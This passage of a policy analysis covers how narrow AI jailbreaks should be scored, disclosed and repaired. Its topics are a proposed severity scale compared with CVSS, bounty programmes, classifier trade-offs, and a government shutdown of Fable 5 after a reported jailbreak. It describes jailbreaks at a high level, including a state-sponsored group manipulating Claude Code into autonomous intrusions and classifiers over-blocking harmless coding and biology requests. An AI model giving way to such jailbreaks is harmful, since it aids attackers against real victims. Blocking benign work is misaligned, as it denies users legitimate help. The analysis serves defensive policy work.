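| 0 | Other public models do the same work equally well | Scoring stops at CJS-0 |
| 1 | Other models can do it, but need more attempts or more guidance | Total of 3 |
| 4 | The technique gives access to Mythos's most dangerous abilities | Total of 6 |

Anthropic's published results support a score of 0. A 1 is still possible because the company has disclosed so little about its comparison. The officials who reportedly believed Amazon had found a way into the dangerous parts of Mythos would presumably have chosen a 3 or 4, but nothing published about the model's output supports a score that high.

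Anthropic and the government could therefore have agreed on three of the four axes and still reached opposite conclusions. With the scale, they would at least have seen that they first needed to settle whether other models could do the same work.

None of Anthropic's three reasons for raising the level seems to apply. The company described the flaws as known and minor, by the end of June it had trained a classifier to block the technique, and nobody has reported that the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another. But if the technique later revealed something that no other model could find, an assessor would have to score it again.

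### What security teams learned from CVSS

The CJS scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as an example of an agreed standard. CVSS gives each software vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), assessors start with base metrics, which describe properties that stay the same over time and for all users. They can add threat metrics, which change over time, and environmental metrics, which depend on the user's systems. If they leave these out, both default to the worst case.

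The CJS scale has no equivalent of the CVSS base metrics. Capability gain and discoverability both change over time, so a CJS level means little without a date. Anthropic also doesn't discuss what to assume when nobody has compared the jailbroken model with others. If assessors assumed the worst, as in CVSS, the Amazon jailbreak would have started with a high score on 12 June and dropped to CJS-0 once Anthropic had tested the other models. This approach seems better than assuming the best, because it gives the developer a reason to run the tests quickly, whereas assuming the best would let a developer keep a dangerous jailbreak at CJS-0 by not running them.

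Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a reasonable start but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years, US federal agencies and many companies decided which vulnerabilities to fix first mainly by their base scores. These scores measure how bad a vulnerability could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether an attacker could reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research that found prioritising by CVSS severity alone was no better than fixing vulnerabilities at random.

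Two other systems fill some of these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features, including data from companies and services that observe attacks. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the effort it would take to fix vulnerabilities in order of CVSS score.

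Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers questions about the vulnerability, such as how much physical harm could result, and the answers lead to a recommended priority. The *SSVC Calculator* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains that different users, such as those who write a patch and those who install it, can use different trees. Resilient Cyber writes that CISA has since formally replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC.

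Log4Shell is an example of how much a score depends on what it is meant to measure. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* gives Log4Shell's EPSS score as of February 2024, more than two years after the patch.

| System | What it estimates | Result for Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe the vulnerability is | 10 out of 10 |
| EPSS | How likely attackers are to exploit it within 30 days | 97.6%, higher than for 99.998% of catalogued vulnerabilities |
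| SSVC | How urgently a particular organisation should act | Depends on the organisation |
| CJS | How much a jailbreak that finds it adds to attackers' abilities | CJS-0 today |

These results are consistent. Log4Shell was still extremely dangerous in 2024 because attackers knew all about it and many were using it. For the same reason, a jailbroken model that pointed it out would have given them no new information. A CJS-0 rating therefore doesn't indicate whether the vulnerability itself needs fixing, and people used to CVSS could easily misread it.

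The main lesson from EPSS is that actual use matters, but none of the four CJS axes measures it. This is odd, because Anthropic's June example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. An assessor could raise the level for active use, since Anthropic's list is open-ended, but a separate entry in the rating would be better. Developers are well placed to provide this information. Anthropic keeps 30 days of Fable 5 traffic and can search it for a known technique, whereas the maker of an ordinary program often cannot see who is attacking its customers.

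A jailbreak version of EPSS seems a long way off, because such a statistical model needs a large record of which vulnerabilities attackers went on to exploit, and no comparable public record exists for jailbreaks.

Resilient Cyber also wants scores to reflect where a model is deployed. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems without supervision. This argument is strong when an outsider manipulates someone else's deployed model, but weaker in a case like Amazon's, where the customer uses the jailbreak and chooses what to connect the model to. Anthropic could reasonably score the technique once and let each company adjust the score for its own systems, but Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never made such adjustments with CVSS.

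### Is it valid to add up the scores?

The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks but do not measure how far apart they are. A 4 for capability gain is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Two points for breadth may also matter much more or much less than two points for discoverability.

Consider two hypothetical jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
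|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Jailbreak X gives experts a major advantage against one target, while jailbreak Y gives a little help with several tasks. Their total scores are equal, so they get the same provisional severity level. That is correct if every point triples the expected harm. But if a point of capability gain triples the harm and a point on any other axis increases it by only 50%, X is eight times as harmful as Y. Nobody has published data that would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

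The assessor can correct the error in this direction by raising X's level. But the result then depends more on judgement and less on arithmetic, and two assessors may not make the same correction.

Researchers could instead estimate the harm directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) does this for AI-assisted attacks in general, using estimates from expert workshops and language models. For a jailbreak, one could multiply the number of attackers likely to use it, the increase in each attacker's chance of success, and the damage from a successful attack. For example, if two attackers each gain 30 percentage points and a successful attack costs the victim $20 million, the jailbreak adds $12 million in expected damage. It adds $1 million if fifty attackers each gain two points and a successful attack costs $1 million.

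Such estimates have units, so people can add them and check them against later events. But if each of the three inputs could be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. A scale with five broad levels is less likely to suggest false precision, and the evidence on a newly reported jailbreak probably can't support a finer one.

Counting tasks to measure breadth can understate how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic found this when it analysed malicious use of its models with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. A state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into targets around the world with little human help. The group used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk actors, yet Anthropic's risk-scoring method gave the operation the maximum score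 of 100. The danger came largely from how much of the work the model did by itself, which the catalogue did not yet cover.

The CJS scale partly accounts for this. An assessor gives a higher score for ease when the model does more of the work, and a higher score for capability gain when the model greatly speeds up experts. But a jailbreak that gets a model to carry out a series of ordinary steps unaided could still score too low if the assessor compares the steps with existing tools one at a time and finds nothing new.

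### Would two assessors agree?

Researchers disagree even about whether a jailbreak has worked. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods of judging success as inconsistent, subjective and out of line with human judgement. Its own method breaks a harmful question into smaller questions, scores the answer to each, and combines the scores using weights. Assessors could measure capability gain in a similar way, by listing the steps in an attack and comparing the jailbroken model with other tools on each one. They would also need to compare performance on the whole sequence, for the reason given above.

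If two assessors agree on each axis 80% of the time, independently of the other axes, they will agree on all four only 41% of the time. Many of their disagreements will not matter, because nearby totals often fall into the same level. But a disagreement about whether capability gain is 0 or 1 always matters, and that single point could move a broad, easy and public technique from CJS-0 to one of the upper levels.

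Small errors will therefore have the largest effect where the decision is hardest. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing worked examples of jailbreaks that barely earn a 1, and by having several people score capability gain separately before they discuss it. If the scorers disagree, the developer could report both levels and explain why.

### Which tools belong in the baseline?

Because capability gain is measured against current tools, a jailbreak can drop to CJS-0 without anyone repairing it. Developers therefore have to rescore unrepaired jailbreaks as new models come out. They also have to record the date and the tools they used for comparison, as in "CJS-0 in June 2026, compared with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7", so that the score can be checked and updated.

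Anthropic has not settled whether another company's model belongs in the baseline if an attacker would have to jailbreak that model too. This did not matter in the Amazon case, because Anthropic said other models found the flaws without a jailbreak. It would matter a lot for more dangerous requests. Researchers at FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars each. If jailbroken models count as existing tools, the least protected capable model on the market could lower the severity scores of every other model's jailbreaks.

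0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, an ongoing effort to score jailbreaks, also takes CVSS as its inspiration. *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats a technique that breaks ten models as more severe than one that breaks a single model. The CJS scale could do the opposite and lower the score because nine other models give the same answer.

0DIN's score is useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's for estimating how much one company would achieve by fixing its own model. If a technique works on ten models and no unjailbroken tool can match the result, it would be perverse for all ten companies to rate it CJS-0 because the other nine models are also vulnerable. The baseline should therefore include only what attackers can get from other models without a jailbreak, or at least exclude models that the same technique has broken.

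### Who should give the score?

Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low rating for the Amazon jailbreak. Within weeks of the export controls, it published a scale that depends mainly on capability gain, which had also been its main defence. This does not make the scale wrong, and Amazon was one of the partners in the project. But the developer chooses the comparison, runs it and reports the result, so outsiders have good reason to check the most important score themselves.

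Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen to jailbreak findings but contest their severity. With a published scale, developers and researchers would at least have to say which axis they disagree about. The researcher could also repeat the comparison with other public models if the developer shared what it had given those models.

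Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and recommends moving the work to an independent body. It favours OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security that is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS covers many kinds of AI vulnerability besides jailbreaks, including poisoned training data, and its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the NSA and the US standards agency NIST. Resilient Cyber's writer is also a founding member and acknowledges the bias.

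In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS and says it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the four axes in the July draft. The fourth, discoverability, is missing from Ferreira's short description, but the Forum may have kept it or made it part of ease of deployment.

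An industry body has now proposed a standard of this kind. In July there was only a draft from one company and its partners. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Membership does not show that each company has agreed to use the system. If all six did, Anthropic's competitors would rate their jailbreaks in the same terms, and an unusually lenient rating would be easier to spot. The scores would still come from companies with an interest in the result. The developers of Grok and Kimi are also not on the list, although their models affect the baseline for everyone else.

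Outsiders cannot easily do all of the scoring. They can test other public models, but only the developer can search its own traffic for earlier uses of a technique or compare the jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards. The developer could reasonably propose a score and publish its evidence, and an outside tester could repeat the comparison whenever the result is close to zero or disputed.

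### Biology and chemistry

The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity. Its four axes could apply to biological and chemical weapons too, but capability gain would be much harder to score. Testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see if it works, but they cannot safely or legally make a weapon to check a model's instructions. If two models gave equally convincing answers but only one answer would work, comparing the text alone would wrongly show no capability gain.

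0DIN's framework scores some of these subjects, with modules on nerve agents, anthrax and the misuse of gene editing, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion*. Each module gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model has produced. The framework combines this with the number of models affected and how easily the technique carries over to other subjects. But the amount of prohibited content doesn't show how much it adds to what a user can do. A complete answer that anyone could copy from a library book might score close to 100, while a single detail whose absence had held up an expert for months might score very little.

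The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is easier to compare across subjects. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares it across chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which could help assessors score ease of weaponization and discoverability.

The designers of a severity scale would have to decide whether a given level should mean the same amount of harm in every subject. The worst biological attacks could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. If the levels were not comparable across subjects, a level 2 in biology might deserve a faster response than a level 3 in cybersecurity, and an official who received both ratings on the same day could easily deal with the wrong one first.

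## How are narrow jailbreaks reported and repaired?

A developer can score and repair only the jailbreaks it knows about. Amazon, as a major investor in Anthropic, could report its finding directly to the company. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts and depend on whatever reporting programme the developer offers. Few of these programmes accept narrow jailbreaks, and the large rewards are for universal ones.

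### The reporting programmes

On 30 June 2026, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic announced a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers submit their findings through HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

The programme pays nothing, but its terms are unusually open. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave described them in an August essay in AI Frontiers. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers.

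The biology programmes pay well but are much more secretive. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted get free access to a model with its current classifiers. They may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

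OpenAI also selects applicants for its biology programme and requires an NDA. OpenAI said the NDA for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | NDA | May researchers publish? | May they warn other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
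| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, with smaller awards possible for partial wins | $50,000 | Yes | The NDA covers all findings | No stated exception to the NDA |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms ask only about biology.

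Someone who finds a narrow biology jailbreak has no obvious place to report it. As of January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a public form for reporting jailbreaks, but the form was only for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as an attacker taking over a user's AI agent. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from it, but may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It is unclear whether retraining a classifier would count as such a step.

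OpenAI's top reward for ordinary security flaws is more than three times what it offers for a universal biology jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the top reward goes to exceptional critical findings.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google users can mark a response as unsafe, but they cannot explain how they got it and receive no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

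### The case for changing the system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that jailbreak disclosure is broken. A researcher who will not sign an NDA can post the jailbreak online, where criminals may use it, or keep quiet. Testing a model for harmful answers also violates most developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but this "safe harbour" may not apply if the company's programme excludes jailbreaks.

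They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though admitting to a serious jailbreak would hurt their reputation. Fear of lawsuits may give companies another motive to ignore reports, since someone harmed later could use a company's record of a known risk to show negligence. The essay has no direct evidence that any company has ignored reports for this reason.

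Anthropic's public form was accepting universal biology jailbreaks by January, so the essay overstates its case when it says that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. The form is a narrow exception, though, and its page does not promise a reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's open cyber programme and its closed biology programme to outside pressure after the export controls, and the timing supports this. But biology also warrants more secrecy because a report may contain instructions that remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to say that a jailbreak existed and that the company took four months to fix it.

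The essay proposes four changes that developers could make now:

- NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They should also allow researchers to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
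- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement for this, but the public cannot see how much they use it.

Later, an independent clearing house would take over much of the work. It would grade each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay researchers from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish statistics, including how long each fix took. In June, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposed giving a similar job to two US government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models.

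Developers have some reasonable objections to disclosure programmes. Google, according to the essay, considers these programmes the wrong tool because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. This seems more plausible for requests with no innocent purpose than for requests about finding flaws in code.

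Minor jailbreaks are also so numerous that a company paying for all of them would mostly be buying harmless findings. It could instead pay only for those that score above zero for capability gain. But the essay cites an earlier warning by Anthropic that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well. Anthropic's cyber programme is unpaid, so it does little to address that risk.

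### How disclosure works for software

The proposals borrow from coordinated disclosure, the usual procedure for software vulnerabilities. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch, while the finder keeps quiet for an agreed period, usually a few months. They then publish the details and users install the patch. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

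Anthropic follows much the same procedure when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to notify the maker as soon as possible, suggest a fix where it can, and send no more reports than the maker can handle. It also publishes target timelines for disclosure. That policy does not generally cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on the most severe class of jailbreaks, but its June and July posts set no deadline for fixing narrow ones.

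Coordinators have already handled some jailbreaks in this way. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) warned in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) about two techniques that worked on several AI services. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part.

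### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch

A jailbreak can rarely be repaired as cleanly as a missing security check. If a website resets passwords without checking who asked, a programmer can add the check, which stops the old attack every time without affecting legitimate users. CNAS explains that a language model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and that no model generalises perfectly from them. Training on a reported jailbreak moves this boundary, but the model may then block harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak and may still answer a reworded version.

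The problem is worst when the jailbreak looks like ordinary work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted an argument that the prompts in the Amazon case worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic partly accepts the general point, since its draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that rely on a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to fix.

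It is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports a complaint from a security researcher who had found several jailbreaks with colleagues from CERT. Two worked on Claude, and he says Anthropic marked them as resolved. He says he tried one again shortly before the company went public in November, and exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic did not answer his later reports.

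This is one researcher's account. The fix may never have worked, or it may have worked on one model and been lost in a later one. To rule out the second possibility, a developer has to keep old jailbreaks and test every new model and classifier against them, much as programmers keep tests for old bugs.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is harder to disclose safely than a flaw in a shared component such as Log4j. The component's maintainers can write one patch for everyone, but each company has to train its own safeguards against a jailbreak, and publishing after the first company finishes would expose the others. This is worse if an NDA prevents the researcher from warning them. If the request is dual-use, another company may also see nothing to fix, because its model allows the request without a jailbreak.

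Jailbreaks are in one respect easier to repair than flaws in ordinary software, because a developer can update the classifiers on its own servers and protect all users at once, whereas many Log4j users had to install a patch themselves. Open-weight models lack this advantage because people who have downloaded a model can keep using the old version.

### The classifier that Anthropic added

To repair the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

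The figure applies to one specific technique, so it is not the share of all cyber jailbreaks that the classifier stops. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or how the classifier performs when someone rewords the request, which is the first thing an attacker would try.

Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Claude Opus 4.8, which matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's own tests. A user who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same answer from the older model, unless that model's own safeguards stop it. The classifier does little to stop users from getting what Amazon's researchers obtained. It is more useful as a precaution, in case the same technique could have made Fable 5 find harder flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

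Anthropic says the new classifier introduced in the repair flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not published how much more often. Anthropic itself counts debugging as benign, so these blocks are errors.

### What an extra catch costs

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such errors add up. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two classifiers.

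| | Looser classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests flagged | 2% | 5% |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 49,950 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 4.7% | 2.0% |

The stricter classifier catches nine more harmful requests but blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each additional harmful request caught. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, that ratio would be about 33,300 to one.

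Whether this is worth it depends on what the extra catch prevents. If each mistaken block wastes two minutes, 3,330 of them waste 111 hours. That is well worth it to stop an attack on a hospital's computers, but it achieves nothing if the attacker can get the same answer from another model a minute later. A developer should therefore accept many more false positives to stop a jailbreak that gives attackers a large capability gain than to stop one like Amazon's.

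The change also affects some users more than others. Someone who makes one request a week will hardly notice it. For a programmer who makes 20 requests in a session, the chance of at least one mistaken block rises from 33% to 64%, assuming each harmless request has the same independent chance of being flagged. In practice, people whose harmless work resembles restricted requests would be blocked more often than this.

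### Complaints and later adjustments

Independent testers ran into Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, pointed out that testing without the classifiers measures a model the public cannot use, and that scores obtained with them can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Tests of whether a jailbreak still works have the same two problems.

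Anthropic's clearest attempt to reduce mistaken blocks was in biology. In August, it reported that an update had cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. For the update, the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked outside and internal experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

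Users should now get more answers about symptoms, lab results and classroom biology. The classifier still blocks dual-use work in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gain much less.

An update like this can be better than switching between the two settings in the example above, because a classifier that has learned finer distinctions can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement reduced safety.

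Anthropic changed which cybersecurity requests it allows. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, so it probably allows some of what Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block two months earlier.

### Verified access for defenders

A developer can also relax safeguards only for people it has vetted. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026), Anthropic said its generally available models still "block most cyber work". It offered approved security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks.

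*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the programme, describes three levels of access. The first, Defense Access, is for work such as responding to attacks and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply. The second, Red Team Access, covers penetration testing and is only for organisations. The third is Specialized Access. Each higher level has fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements.

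Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of approved customers on 5 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, the model developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Verified access avoids much of the dual-use problem, but it shifts much of the risk from the prompt to the account. A criminal who steals a verified user's login may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously, since the Korean summary says users with Defense Access must switch to phishing-resistant login by 15 December 2026 and stop using API keys, which work like passwords for software.

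Vetting can fail too, as it did if the White House was right about a China-linked organisation's access to Mythos.

Members also accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). They must let Anthropic retain their data, which may be impossible for a security firm that has promised to keep its clients' unfixed flaws secret. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has a separate system for businesses that monitors for misuse automatically without retaining data. If that system works well, Anthropic could perhaps extend it to verified defenders.

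Verified access may not help many of the people whose harmless requests are blocked because of the June repair. Suppose 20,000 of the 49,950 harmless requests blocked by the stricter classifier come from security professionals, and all of them get verified access. The classifier would still wrongly block 29,950 requests, about 10,000 more than the looser classifier blocks without verification. Most of those requests would come from ordinary programmers, who have little reason to apply to a cybersecurity programme just to debug their code.

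Access to a strong model also does not guarantee that the vulnerabilities it finds get fixed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It now offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. The projects get the findings without needing access to a less restricted model, but their maintainers, who are often short of time and money, still have to make the repairs.

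## When should a government act on a narrow jailbreak?

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, no published rule defined how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would step in. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". Officials had little more than a day to decide, and they started from one company's report about another company's product.

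### The case for acting quickly

Officials who hear of a new jailbreak don't know how broadly it works. Amazon's researchers had tested their jailbreak on code whose flaws they already knew, so nobody knew what flaws the model would find in harder code. Finding out takes days of testing, and anyone else who discovers the jailbreak can use it in the meantime.

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but with more safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official could therefore reasonably treat a finding about Fable 5 as urgent, even if they would ignore the same finding about a weaker model.

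Wrongly restricting a model is easier to undo than wrongly leaving it available, because a government can restore access but cannot take back an exploit that an attacker has already copied.

Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a technique gives users access to the model's most dangerous abilities. If it does, leaving the model online during three days of tests would lead to $2 billion in damage. Suspending the model costs its users $20 million a day. A three-day suspension is worthwhile because it prevents $100 million in expected damage at a cost of $60 million. But if the tests lower the estimate to 0.5%, another three days of suspension would prevent only $10 million in expected damage for the same $60 million. Officials can therefore justify a short suspension on weak evidence, but they need evidence that the danger is real to justify a longer one.

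Officials also had to decide whether to trust Anthropic's assessment of its own product. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the government's dealings with it had created a lack of trust. *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, The Executive Brief's summary of press reports, says officials felt they had "proof" after consulting the NSA. Amodei reportedly asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

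Distrust is a good reason for the government to run its own tests but a poor reason for a shutdown, because it has no bearing on how dangerous the jailbreak is.

### The case against a shutdown

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic objected that one narrow, potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This follows if no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The standard would also affect models already on the market, since the security company 0DIN counted far more working jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 than of Fable 5.

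The government never announced such a standard, though, and it could have defended a narrower one that covered only models with exceptional hacking abilities. Most models would then be safe from recall. But every new frontier model would probably have a narrow jailbreak, so the companies building the strongest models would face much the same problem.

A shutdown also takes the model away from defenders. The directive covered Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners were using to secure critical software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. In UK AISI's comparison, open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The 18 days of export controls equal 9% to 15% of that lead. Defenders lost less than that because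 they still had other models and some regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the process and takes no side on the jailbreak itself. Rasser argues that the government needed a structured way to test the claim and choose a proportionate remedy, even if its technical case was sound. Without one, "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes". Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic's success, but a direct competitor could influence the government in the same way.

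Rasser notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought to limit how its models would be used. He thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his argument does not depend on it. A published standard would make such suspicions easier to check.

Shutdowns could also discourage companies from telling the government about jailbreaks, because a report could lead to the loss of a partner's product or, later, their own. On 4 June, before the directive, Meserole (2026) asked Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* for clearer guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law.

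### Why an export control fits badly

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which also cover foreign nationals inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it stopped the service for everyone. Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this appeared to be the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

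Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

It is unclear whether the law covers this use. Rasser, citing an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the model stays in the United States even if the person prompting it is foreign. The government could reply that a deemed export doesn't have to leave the country. But the deemed-export rules concern the release of technology or source code, and someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers, not the model.

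Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority" the government could rely on. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Even if the order was lawful, it was poorly suited to a jailbreak. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied by excluding foreigners and leaving the jailbreak open to everyone else. An export control makes more sense as a response to the administration's other reported worry, that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

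### The executive order and Anthropic's commitments

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the directive. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but does not require it, and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Commerce Department then required a licence for two models. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so for this model at least, the system was not voluntary in practice.

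The order has three main parts:

- Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*).
- Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).
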